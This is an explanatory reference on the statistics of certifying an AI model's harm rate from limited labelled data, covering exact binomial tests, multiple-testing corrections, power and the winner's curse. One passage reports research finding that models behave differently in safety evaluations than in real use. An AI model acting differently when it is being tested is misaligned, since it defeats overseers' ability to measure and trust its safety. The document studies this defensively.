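# Dividing limited evaluation data between choosing a model and certifying its safety

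## The two jobs that evaluation data must do

An AI developer preparing a release usually has several versions of a system to choose from, such as models with different training, one model under different instructions, or one safety filter at different thresholds. The developer runs the versions on a collection of test inputs, and someone labels each response as harmful or harmless. The developer then uses the labels for two jobs: choosing a version and showing that the chosen version is safe enough to release. Unless labels are plentiful, setting aside more of them for one job can leave too few for the other. The developer also can't simply reuse the labels from the first job as evidence of safety, because the best version's score is probably due partly to luck (the winner's curse).

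Statisticians have developed several ways to divide or share the labels, and using one example throughout makes them easier to compare. A developer has 1,000 prompts and 8 candidate models. Experts can judge any candidate's response to any prompt, and each prompt counts as one labelled example no matter how many candidates answer it. The developer wants to release one model whose rate of harmful responses is below 1%, and will accept at most a 5% chance of approving a model that breaks this limit.

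### What a certificate guarantees

A candidate is a model, prompt, policy or threshold that the developer could choose. Its risk, R, is its true rate of harmful responses over the population of inputs that the test prompts come from. Formally, R is the expected value of L, which is 1 if the candidate's response to a random input is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The developer never observes R, only the share of harmful responses in a sample. The limit, α, is the highest risk that counts as safe, here 1%. A candidate's margin is the gap between its risk and the limit. Selection data are the labelled examples that the developer uses to choose among candidates, and certification data are those used to test whether the chosen candidate is safe enough.

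A certificate is a statement, resting on a statistical test, that a candidate's risk is at or below α. Samples vary, so a useful test will sometimes err, and the developer fixes in advance how often it may do so in the dangerous direction. This is the failure probability δ, here 5%. The guarantee reads:

Pr(the procedure returns a model with risk above α) ≤ δ

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, state the guarantee the other way round: the risk of the chosen setting is at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. The form above also allows the procedure to return no model, since all 8 candidates may be unsafe or the data may be too limited to tell. The University of Massachusetts tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* calls this outcome "No Solution Found". Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues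 introduced in 2019, let a user set limits on unwanted behaviour and a failure probability for each limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same design to training language models on human preferences. Its algorithm picks a candidate with one part of the data, uses the other part to compute a high-confidence upper bound on unsafe behaviour, and returns no model if the bound is too high.

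The 5% limits how often the procedure issues a false certificate over repeated draws of the data, not the share of certificates that are false. Suppose 90 of 100 developers have only unsafe candidates. They may receive up to 4.5 false certificates on average. If the other 10 have safe candidates and obtain a certificate half the time, they receive 5 true ones on average. Nearly half of the certificates could then be false, even though every developer kept to the 5% limit.

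A procedure is valid if its real failure probability is no more than the stated δ. Even a procedure that never returns a model is valid, so a useful procedure also needs power, the probability that a truly safe candidate receives a certificate. The methods for dividing data differ mostly in how much power they give up and what they must assume to stay valid.

Farzaneh and Simeone also note that, even with the guarantee, the chosen model may not be the best candidate, will still fail on some inputs, and may not perform equally well across conditions. The overall risk can therefore hide a much higher risk for some users. If one group of users sends 5% of the prompts and receives harmful responses at a rate of 10%, while everyone else receives them at a rate of 0.4%, the overall risk is 0.88% and the model counts as safe.

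### Why labels are scarce and the jobs compete

Often only an expert can recognise a harmful response, and expert reading is slow. Developers and researchers therefore use other language models as judges, and then need human labels to check the judge. For *SayDo*, a benchmark of safety in robot control, Alt (2026) had a language model judge 12,658 answers and labelled a random 50 of them by hand. The two agreed on 48, but the judge had marked only three of the 50 as unsafe, and Alt disagreed with two of those three verdicts. The 50 labels therefore provided almost no evidence about the rare, unsafe answers, though they provided quite a lot about the common, safe ones.

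Rare harms cause the same problem in the running example. A model with a risk of 0.5% will give about five harmful responses to 1,000 prompts, and a model right at the limit will give about ten. A difference of only about five responses in 1,000 therefore separates a comfortably safe model from a borderline one.

Setting separate requirements for different groups of users leaves fewer labels for each test. If the 1% limit must hold for each of four equally represented groups, each group has only 250 of the 1,000 prompts. The Seldonian tutorial gives each requirement its own test and its own δ. If a model must pass every test, adding groups does not raise the risk of a false certificate, because a model that breaks one group's limit would still pass that group's test at most 5% of the time. Adding groups does reduce power, because a safe model could fail any of the four tests by chance, and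 each test uses only a quarter of the data.

When the 1,000 prompts have to cover both jobs, using more of them for selection helps the developer find a better model but leaves fewer for proving that a good model is safe. Suppose the developer spends 100 on selection and keeps 900 for certification. A candidate with a risk of 2% will answer all 100 selection prompts harmlessly about 13% of the time. It can then tie with a far safer rival, so the developer may choose the wrong model and fail to certify it. Using 900 prompts for selection makes the choice much more reliable but leaves only 100 for certification. A model right at the risk limit would answer all 100 harmlessly 37% of the time, so even a perfect result would not be enough to certify a model.

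### What every certificate assumes

However the data is divided, the test must still reflect the conditions in which the model will be used. The guarantee depends on five assumptions, and most of them can fail without showing in the labels.

The examples must be independent draws from the population. Several answers to one prompt don't count as independent draws, because a model that fails a prompt once tends to fail it again. This effect can be strong, as in Alt's benchmark of eleven tasks, each of which pairs an innocent instruction with a hidden hazard. Six models each ran every task ten times per setting. When the models saw the scene as an image, they chose the unsafe action in 57 of 60 runs of a task about lighting a candle near a curtain, and in none of the 60 runs of a task about putting away a kitchen knife. Alt therefore treated each task, rather than each run, as the unit of evidence.

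The size of the loss can be estimated with a standard approximation. If a developer collects m answers to each prompt, and answers to the same prompt have correlation ρ, then n answers carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 100 prompts, ten answers to each and a correlation of 0.5, the developer has 1,000 labels but the equivalent of roughly 180 independent examples. Paraphrases of one prompt cause the same problem and are harder to spot.

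The test inputs must also resemble the inputs the model receives in use. Alt gave the same models the same tasks in a series of settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. It rose from 2% to 80% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but did not measurably rise for the three models with closed weights. A certificate based on chat prompts would have been roughly right for some of these models as robot controllers and badly wrong for others, and the developer could not have told which from the chat data.

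Labels must be correct, or at least not biased towards "harmless". A labeller who misses one harmful response in five makes a true risk of 1.2% look like 0.96%, which is under the limit. Collecting more labels of the same quality does not correct this error, because it only makes the estimate of 0.96% more precise.

The model must not change between the test and its use. A new system prompt, a changed threshold or an update by the supplier creates a different candidate with its own risk. Developers who build on someone else's model may not be able to prevent such changes. Alt notes that the three closed models in the benchmark may change or disappear.

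Finally, the model must behave in the test as it does in use, which is a concern now that models often recognise tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models studied by OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure moved the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions.

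A gap of the kind that Hsu and Arnesen found reduces power, because a model that looks worse in tests than it is will miss certificates it deserves. The opposite gap destroys validity, because unsafe models can then be certified. How a model interprets a test can shift its behaviour in either direction, so a developer cannot assume that the error is on the cautious side. The statistical methods do not correct for this error, because they assume that the sampled responses are representative of the responses in use.

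### P-values and the union bound

Nearly every method for dividing the data uses p-values and the union bound. A p-value turns a count of harmful responses into a decision about one candidate, and the union bound limits the failure probability when there are several decisions to make.

To certify a single candidate, the developer starts by assuming that its risk is above the limit, then checks whether the data would be surprising if that were true. The p-value is the probability that a model exactly at the limit would do at least as well as the candidate did. Suppose a candidate, fixed before anyone looked at the data, gives 4 harmful responses to the 1,000 prompts. A model with a risk of exactly 1% would give 4 or fewer about 2.9% of the time, so the p-value is 0.029. This is below δ, so the candidate receives a certificate. With 5 harmful responses, the p-value would be 0.066 and the candidate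 would not receive one. The comparison with exactly 1% covers every unsafe model, because a model with a higher risk is even less likely to give so few harmful responses.

An unsafe candidate therefore gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, which makes the test valid. A p-value of 0.029 does not mean that the model has a 2.9% chance of being unsafe. That chance also depends on how common unsafe models were to begin with, as the example of the 100 developers showed.

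The p-values here come from the exact probabilities of each count (the binomial distribution), because approximations can be inaccurate when harms are rare. The Seldonian tutorial computes its upper bound from the Student t-statistic, which assumes that the average of the data follows a bell curve. Its example is a regression problem with large samples, so this assumption is reasonable there. On the 1,000 prompts, however, the same formula would certify a model with 5 harmful responses. A model right at the limit has a 6.6% chance of producing 5 or fewer, so the real failure probability could be as high as that instead of the stated 5%. The difference is modest here but is much larger with smaller samples. When a sample contains no harmful responses, the formula puts the upper bound at zero, whatever the sample size.

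When the developer tests more than one candidate, the union bound limits the chance of at least one false certificate. Under this bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. It can be less because the sum counts twice the cases in which two events happen together. If the developer tests all 8 candidates at 5% each, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 8 × 5% = 40%. Farzaneh and Simeone give the example of 50 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 39.5%, below the union bound of 50%.

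The 8 candidates are not independent in this sense, because they answer the same prompts and an unusually easy batch makes all of them look safer. The union bound still applies, since it holds however the events are related. To keep the total error probability at or below 5%, the developer can test each candidate at 5% / 8, or 0.625%. Then, with probability at least 95%, no unsafe candidate receives a certificate, and the developer may release any candidate that does receive one. The test for each candidate is stricter as a result. On 1,000 prompts, a candidate may now give at most 2 harmful responses, while a single candidate fixed in advance could have given up to 4.

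## How many labelled examples a certificate needs

Before collecting any labels, a developer can calculate how many a certificate will need. This calculation assumes a single candidate, chosen before the developer looks at the certification data. The failure probability determines how many harmful responses the test can allow, and the power is the chance that a safe candidate stays within that number.

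### The exact binomial test

The simplest case is a perfect result. A candidate with a risk of exactly α answers one random prompt harmlessly with probability 1 − α, and n independent prompts with probability (1 − α)^n. The developer can certify on a perfect result only if this probability is at most δ:

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With α at 1% and δ at 5%, n must be at least 299. If the developer divides δ among the 8 candidates, each must pass at 0.625%, and n rises to 505. Making the test eight times stricter therefore takes only about 1.7 times as many examples, because n grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. Lowering the limit α increases n much faster, because n is roughly 3/α when δ is 5%. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 examples, and a limit of 0.01% takes 29,956.

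Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared these requirements with the sizes of eight widely used test suites. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough to support a 1% limit if the model gives no harmful responses. The largest has 2,100, too few for a 0.1% limit.

For a candidate that gives k harmful responses, the p-value introduced in the previous section is:

p = Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k

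C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n responses are harmful.

The Clopper–Pearson bound (1934) uses the same calculation to give an upper bound on the risk. The bound is the risk at which k or fewer harmful responses would have probability δ. Any higher risk would make so few harmful responses even less likely, so the developer can rule it out. The bound is at or below α exactly when the p-value is at or below δ, so the test and the bound always lead to the same decision. On 1,000 prompts, the bound is 0.30% after no harmful responses and 0.91% after 4.

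Software usually computes the bound as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this form to certify prompts for a language model that screens inputs for attacks. The risk is the share of attacks that the model misses, so n counts only attacks. If only 100 of a developer's 1,000 labelled inputs are attacks, the developer cannot certify a miss rate below 1%, even if the model catches all 100.

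The test is valid at every sample size because the allowed count is chosen so that a model exactly at the limit stays within it with probability at most δ. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives a similar short proof for the success rate of AI agents. The proof uses no approximation, but it assumes that the examples are independent and that the sample size doesn't depend on the results.

### Fixing the sample size and the unit of evidence

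A developer can easily break the requirement to fix the sample size without noticing. Suppose a developer labels 299 responses and finds one that is harmful. The candidate fails, but a test on 473 examples would have allowed one harmful response, so the developer labels 174 more. A model whose harm rate is exactly at the limit would pass at one of the two stages 7.6% of the time. Adding a third stage at 628 examples, where the test allows two harmful responses, raises this to 9.3%. Each test alone would pass such a model no more than 5% of the time, but the developer has given it several chances to pass. As *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out, a developer who lets the results decide when to stop needs a sequential procedure, which is designed for repeated looks at the data.

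The independence requirement affects what the developer should count. The previous section gave an approximation for how many independent examples a set of correlated answers is worth. Kaur treats it as a rough heuristic and warns against putting the result into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five responses to each prompt. The 95% interval for the share of prompts with a harmful case runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of harmful responses is unknown because the card doesn't report how many there were.

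A simple remedy is to make the independent unit larger. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can follow tens of thousands of events in a single input. Errors within an input may depend on each other, so an input passes only if the model reads every event correctly, and n is the number of inputs. A developer with ten answers per prompt could count a prompt as harmful if any of its answers is harmful. The share of harmful answers can't exceed the share of harmful prompts, so a certificate for the prompts also covers the answers. This reduces the test's power, because a safe model has ten chances to fail each prompt.

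### The power of the test

A test with 299 examples protects against certifying unsafe models, but it often fails safe ones. A model with a risk of 0.2%, one fifth of the limit, produces no harmful responses on 299 prompts only 55% of the time. To pass such models more often, the developer needs enough examples for the test to allow some harmful responses. With a 1% limit and a single test at 5%, the test can allow one harmful response at 473 examples, two at 628, three at 773, four at 913 and five at 1,049. The last of these is slightly more than the running example has.

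If a candidate's true risk is r, meaning each response is harmful with probability r, the power is the probability that it gives no more harmful responses than allowed. The table gives the power for three safe models.

| Certification examples | Harmful responses allowed | Power at 0.1% risk | Power at 0.2% risk | Power at 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 500 | 1 | 91% | 74% | 29% |
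| 800 | 3 | 99% | 92% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 99.6% | 95% | 44% |

If the developer's best model has a risk of 0.2%, moving 200 of the 1,000 prompts from certification to selection lowers power by three percentage points, while moving 500 lowers it by 21. If the best model has a risk of 0.5%, it will probably fail certification even if the developer uses every prompt for certification.

Power jumps at the sample sizes where the test starts to allow one more harmful response, and falls between those sizes. From 773 to 912 examples the test allows three harmful responses, so each extra prompt in that range gives a safe model another chance to fail. For a model with a risk of 0.2%, power is 93% at 773 examples and 89% at 912. At 913 examples the test allows four harmful responses, and power rises to 96%. A developer who certifies with 900 examples therefore has less power than one who certifies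 with 800, and could have used the extra 100 for selection. It makes sense to choose a size at or just above a jump.

The jumps also make the test stricter than necessary. With 1,000 examples, no number of allowed harmful responses gives a failure probability of exactly 5%, so the developer must settle for allowing four, which gives 2.9% and lowers the test's power.

A single response can decide the outcome when the sample is only just large enough. In *Learning to Read Events*, 299 inputs handled without a failure support a success rate of at least 99.003%, just above the 99% target. One failure would lower that bound to 98.4%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports similarly abrupt changes in the bounds on harmful output as the number of samples grows.

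### Why a small margin costs more than many tests

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study systems that act only when their prediction looks reliable, such as a moderation filter that blocks some comments and passes others to a person. Such a system may need a separate certificate for each tool, type of content or group of patients. Their question is how often a finite set of labels can produce a certificate at all. They call this probability availability, and it is the same thing as power. Their formula, in this report's notation, is:

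availability = F(k*; n, r)

F(k; n, r) is the probability of at most k errors in n independent trials, each with error probability r. The number k* is the largest k for which F(k; n, α) is at most the failure probability of the test. If even zero errors would not pass the test, the availability is zero. The formula is exact, and across 432 simulated settings its predictions differed from the observed frequencies by 0.07 percentage points on average.

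Priye and colleagues apply the formula to a system with a true error rate of 5%, a limit of 10% and an overall failure probability of 5%. Certifying a single group 80% of the time requires 179 examples on which the system acts. With fifty groups, each test must pass at one fiftieth of the overall failure probability, and each group needs 450 examples. With five hundred groups, each needs 600. But if there are fifty groups and the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, each group needs 13,407.

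The number of examples needed depends much more on the margin than on the number of tests, which enters through a logarithm, as δ did in the zero-failure formula. The random error in an observed rate shrinks only with the square root of n, so a developer needs about 25 times as many examples to distinguish two rates that are five times closer together. The increase from 450 to 13,407 is closer to thirtyfold, partly because error counts vary more at a rate of 9% than at 5%.

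In the running example, a model with a risk of 0.2% needs 628 examples for 80% power in a single test. Testing it as one of 8 candidates, each at a significance level of 0.625%, raises this to about 1,065. A model with a risk of 0.5% needs about 1,940 even in a single test, and a model with a risk of 0.8% needs roughly 14,000. Finding a model with a lower risk will usually raise the chance of a certificate more than testing fewer candidates.

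Adding tests requires little extra data only when the tests can share examples. The 8 candidates all answer the same prompts, so the developer needs about 1,065 prompts in total. Groups of users cannot share examples, so certifying 50 groups at 450 examples each takes 22,500 examples, compared with 179 for one certificate covering everybody.

The share of failures that a test allows rises slowly towards the limit as the test grows, so certifying a model whose risk is just below the limit takes many examples. *CORE-RL* (2026) tabulates this for control policies trained by reinforcement learning, with a 5% limit and at most a 10% chance of wrongly certifying a policy. The policy needs 45 trial runs if none fails, 306 if ten fail and 1,202 if fifty fail, so even with 1,202 runs, only 4.2% can fail. In the running example, the allowed share of harmful responses is 0.21% with 473 examples and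 0.44% with 913. A model with a risk of 0.5% will exceed the first share 68% of the time and the second 48% of the time.

Comparing models can take even more labels. Kaur calculates that a developer would need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 0.5% risk and a 1% risk. This assumes separate prompts for each model, and testing both on the same prompts can reduce the number. The result still suggests that 1,000 prompts will often be too few to rank close candidates reliably, however the developer divides them.

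The formula requires the candidate's true risk, which the developer doesn't know, and an estimate can be a poor substitute. Priye and colleagues used the formula to decide which groups to merge so that certificates would cover as much traffic as possible. This raised coverage over a simple baseline by 15.7 percentage points with the true error rates, but by only 0.5 points with estimated rates. The shortfall arose partly because such a method favours groupings whose estimated error rates are too low by chance. Noise in the estimates and errors in ranking the groups by reliability also contributed. Calculating power for a range of plausible risks, as in the table above, is safer than relying on one estimate from a few labels.

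### Other bounds and when they fail

The exact binomial test applies only to pass/fail labels. Three common alternatives work for graded scores, such as a harm rating between 0 and 1, and developers sometimes use them for pass/fail labels too. In their formulas, x̄ is the average score and s² is the sample variance.

- Hoeffding: x̄ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)
- Empirical Bernstein: x̄ + √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))
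- Student's t: x̄ + t·s/√n, where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom

*Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) classes the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds as guaranteed for every sample size and every distribution on a known range. Student's t and the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed data, have no such guarantee. The next table applies the three formulas and the exact test to the 1,000 prompts, with a limit of 1% and δ at 5%.

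| Method | Upper bound with 0 harmful | Upper bound with 4 harmful | Most harmful responses allowed | Power at 0.2% risk | Chance of certifying a model right at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 0.30% | 0.91% | 4 | 95% | 2.9% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.86% | 1.80% | 0 | 14% | under 0.01% |
| Hoeffding | 3.87% | 4.27% | cannot certify | 0% | 0% |
| Student's t | 0% | 0.73% | 5 | 98% | 6.6% |

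Hoeffding's bound is valid but too loose to be useful here. Even with no harmful responses, it needs 14,979 examples to certify a 1% limit, about fifty times as many as the exact test. It adds a margin to the observed harm rate that depends only on n and δ, so the margin is the same for a rare harm as for one that happens half the time. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) therefore describes the bound as extremely loose for pass/fail data when the true probability is close to 0 or 1.

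The empirical Bernstein bound exploits the low variance of rare events and needs 862 examples after a perfect result. It has to estimate the variance as well as the average, which takes more examples. In the tests in *Bounding Means of Discrete Distributions* (2021), it was weaker than Hoeffding's bound below about 600 observations. For a score that varies as much as a coin flip, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives values of 0.088 for empirical Bernstein and 0.059 for Hoeffding at 1,000 examples. These results do not apply to rare harms. When every label is harmless, empirical Bernstein is tighter than Hoeffding from about 50 examples onwards, by the formulas above.

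Student's t has the highest power in the table only because it exceeds the 5% error limit. With smaller samples, the error rate can be much higher, because any model with a perfect result is certified. On 100 prompts, a model exactly at the safety limit would pass 37% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* uses Student's t in its main safety test and offers Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative.

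Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, explain why all-zero samples are the hard case. A fair coin lands tails four times in a row 6.25% of the time, so a valid 95% upper bound on the chance of heads must stay above 50% after four tails, even though the sample has no variation. Any method that measures uncertainty only by the variation in the sample will get this wrong. The bootstrap also fails because resampling a set of harmless labels produces only harmless labels.

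Recent work on error bars for language-model evaluations reaches similar conclusions about the approximate methods. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended standard errors based on the normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The intervals had zero width when a model got every question right or every question wrong. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and found that bootstrap intervals were overconfident in nearly every case.

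For pass/fail data, Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo both recommend the Wilson interval, a better approximation that keeps some width even when no failures are observed. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson too wide in practice. This advice is reasonable for reporting a model's accuracy, but less so for a safety certificate. The main simulation by Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, so it measures how well an interval does on average, whereas a certificate's error rate must hold for a model right at the limit. A one-sided 95% Wilson bound would certify a 1% limit after 268 harmless responses, but a model at the limit produces that result 6.8% of the time, more than the 5% allowed. At 1,000 examples, the Wilson bound allows four harmful responses, the same as the exact test, so the developer would gain nothing by using it.

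Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals based on a prior in which every risk is equally likely. The Bayesian upper bound is the same as the Clopper–Pearson bound with one harmless response added to the data. Certification with the Bayesian bound would therefore require 298 harmless responses instead of 299, so the choice hardly matters here.

For graded scores, the simple formulas rarely give the tightest valid bound. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) compared bounds numerically, and neither simple Hoeffding nor empirical Bernstein was ever the tightest. The Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound, which builds up evidence one example at a time, performed best overall. Hoeffding–Bentkus, a refinement of Hoeffding's bound, often did better when the average loss was small, as it is for rare harms. Phan and colleagues developed another family of guaranteed bounds,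 which reduces to Clopper–Pearson when every score is 0 or 1.

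## Why the data that chose a model cannot simply certify it

The calculations so far assumed a single candidate, fixed before the developer saw the certification data. Suppose instead that the developer runs all eight candidates on the 1,000 prompts, picks the one with the fewest harmful responses, and applies the exact binomial test to those same responses. A model passes if it gives at most four harmful responses. One model at the 1% limit passes 2.9% of the time. If all eight models are at the limit and their errors are independent, at least one passes 21% of the time, and the developer will then pick one that passes. On 299 prompts, where a model passes only if it gives no harmful responses, the chance of a pass rises from 5% with one model to 33% with eight.

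Choosing the model with the best score favours candidates that were lucky in the draw of prompts, so the winner's score is, on average, better than its true performance. This bias is called the winner's curse.

### The size of the winner's curse

The simplest case has K equally good candidates, whose scores differ only by normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The winner's score then overstates its true performance by M, the largest of the K errors. To bound the average of M, take any positive number t. The quantity e^(tM) can't exceed the sum of e^(t × error) over all K candidates, and each term of that sum has an average of e^(t²σ²/2). Therefore:

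E[e^(tM)] ≤ K e^(t²σ²/2)

Because the exponential function curves upwards, e^(t E[M]) is at most E[e^(tM)]. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives:

E[M] ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln K)/σ, which gives:

E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln K)

This is a rough guide, accurate only for large K. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that the true average for four candidates is 1.03σ, while the formula gives 1.67σ. For eight candidates, the true average is 1.42σ and the formula gives 2.04σ. The curse grows slowly with the number of candidates, so cutting a shortlist from eight to four reduces it by little more than a quarter.

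When models are compared on harm rates, luck makes the winner's measured rate too low. For a model with a risk of 1%, σ on 1,000 prompts is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000), or 0.31 percentage points. Eight such models would each give ten harmful responses on average, but the lowest count among the eight would average only 5.8, by the exact binomial calculation. The chosen model would therefore appear, on average, to have a risk of 0.58% when its true risk is at the 1% limit. An error of 0.42 points would hardly matter when measuring accuracy, but it is nearly half of this limit.

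Luck matters most when candidates are close, because a clearly better candidate would win without it. With two candidates, the winner's score overstates its safety by s·φ(d/s) on average, where d is the true gap between them, s is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores, and φ is the standard normal density. For example, if a model with a risk of 0.5% and an equally good rival are each tested on 1,000 prompts, the winner's measured harm rate is too low by 0.13 percentage points on average. The error falls to 0.07 points if the rival's risk is 1%, and to 0.002 points if it is 2%.

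Fewer examples make s larger, which increases the noise and makes the same true gap harder to detect. If eight models at the limit are each tested on 100 prompts, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them will answer every prompt harmlessly.

In simulations for *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) picked the highest-scoring candidate and gave it an ordinary 90% confidence interval that ignored the selection. The interval contained the winner's true value 88.8% of the time when the true differences between candidates were large, 77.9% when they were moderate, and 0.85% when there were none.

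### Measurements on language models

To measure the winner's curse, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated a 500-item benchmark on which every candidate had a true score of about 59.6%, so any lead was luck. The best observed score exceeded the true score by 1.5 points with 3 candidates and by 4.0 points with 50.

For 50 candidates, σ√(2 ln K) gives 6.1 points, and the exact average for independent errors is 4.9. The measured figure is lower than both because the candidates answered the same items. An easy set of items raises every score together, so only luck that differs between candidates can affect which one wins. In this simulation, errors on the same item have a correlation of about 0.23, which lowers the prediction from 4.9 to 4.3 points. The developer's 8 models also share their prompts, so their winner's curse should be somewhat smaller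 than independent errors would give.

Zhang and colleagues then compared two equally good systems, one of which always reported the best of 3 candidates. The other came out ahead 48% of the time when it also had 3 candidates and 94% of the time when it had 50, purely because it had tried more. Ordinary 95% intervals around the winning score did not protect against this effect. In a similar simulation, they contained the true value 95.7% of the time with one candidate and 49.3% with 50, and every miss with 50 candidates made the system look better than it was.

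Nobody knows the true scores of models on public leaderboards, so Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the winner's curse by resampling. They repeatedly drew smaller sets of tasks from a benchmark, ranked the models on each set, and measured how far the winner's score there exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then rescaled this excess to the full number of tasks. The estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks and exceeded one point on seven.

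On SWE-bench Verified, which tests 173 systems on 500 software engineering tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, but seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points, so some of the reported records may have been luck.

The leaderboards also show the effects of sample size and of how close the top models' scores are. The two largest adjustments, 3.86 and 3.07 points, came from the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Two other benchmarks, both of customer-service agents, had 114 tasks and seven models each. In the retail benchmark, Xu and colleagues could not separate the top five models, and the leader's score fell by 2.2 points. In the telecoms benchmark, the clear leader's score fell by 0.18 points. Part of that difference arises because the telecoms leader scored 98%, and scores that close to 100%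 vary less.

To check the correction method, Xu and colleagues chose a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it again on the other half. The winner's first score was too high by 2.38 points on average. After the correction, the average error was 0.73 points. In theory, when the models are equally good, halving this inflation takes four times as many tasks.

The largest errors come from systems that improve themselves. Hu and Tang studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round the model writes four new versions, and the loop keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current version on a small selection set. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 held-out items. In a pre-registered study of four model-task combinations, with eight runs each, the final selection-set score exceeded the held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the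 selection set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

Some of that excess builds up because the loop reuses the same items each round, a problem covered in a later section. The first round isolates the effect of a single choice. The gains of versions accepted in that round were overstated by an average of 9.1 points with 16 items, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256.

The overstatement can hide the fact that nothing has improved. The table gives results for searches that started from an already good instruction or program. GEPA is a prompt optimiser that rewrites instructions after a model examines the failures. The TREC and Banking77 tasks involve sorting questions into categories. The reported gain is measured on the selection data and the real gain on the 600 held-out items, both in percentage points.

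| Search | Task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewriting loop | TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Self-rewriting loop | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

A small amount of fresh data removes the bias. When Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used, the reported gain was right on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. A developer could use this method to check whether a prompt search has achieved anything, but 64 examples are far too few for a certificate.

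The curse can occur even with only one candidate. Hu and Tang give the example of a change that makes a system worse by an amount e, measured with a standard error of e. The measurement is right on average. But if the developer keeps the change only when it appears to help, which happens 16% of the time, the measurements in those cases overstate its effect by 1.53e on average. Certification also accepts only favorable measurements. A model with a true harm rate right at the 1% limit can pass a test of 1,000 prompts only if its observed rate is 0.4% or less, so whenever it passes, its observed rate is far below its true rate.

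### Three different guarantees

"At most a 5% chance of certifying an unsafe model" can have three meanings:

- Unconditional validity: Pr(the procedure certifies an unsafe candidate) ≤ δ
- Conditional validity: for every unsafe candidate k, Pr(the procedure certifies k | it selected k) ≤ δ
- Reliability of certificates: Pr(the candidate is unsafe | the procedure certified it) is small

So far, this reference has used unconditional validity, a guarantee calculated over every run of the procedure, including those that select a safe candidate or return no model. Conditional validity is calculated over only the runs that select a particular candidate, and reliability over only those that end in a certificate.

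Conditional validity implies unconditional validity. The overall chance of a false certificate is an average of the chances given each selected candidate, weighted by how often the procedure selects that candidate. If none of those chances exceeds δ, the average does not either. The reverse is not true, because the average can stay below δ while the chance for one candidate exceeds it.

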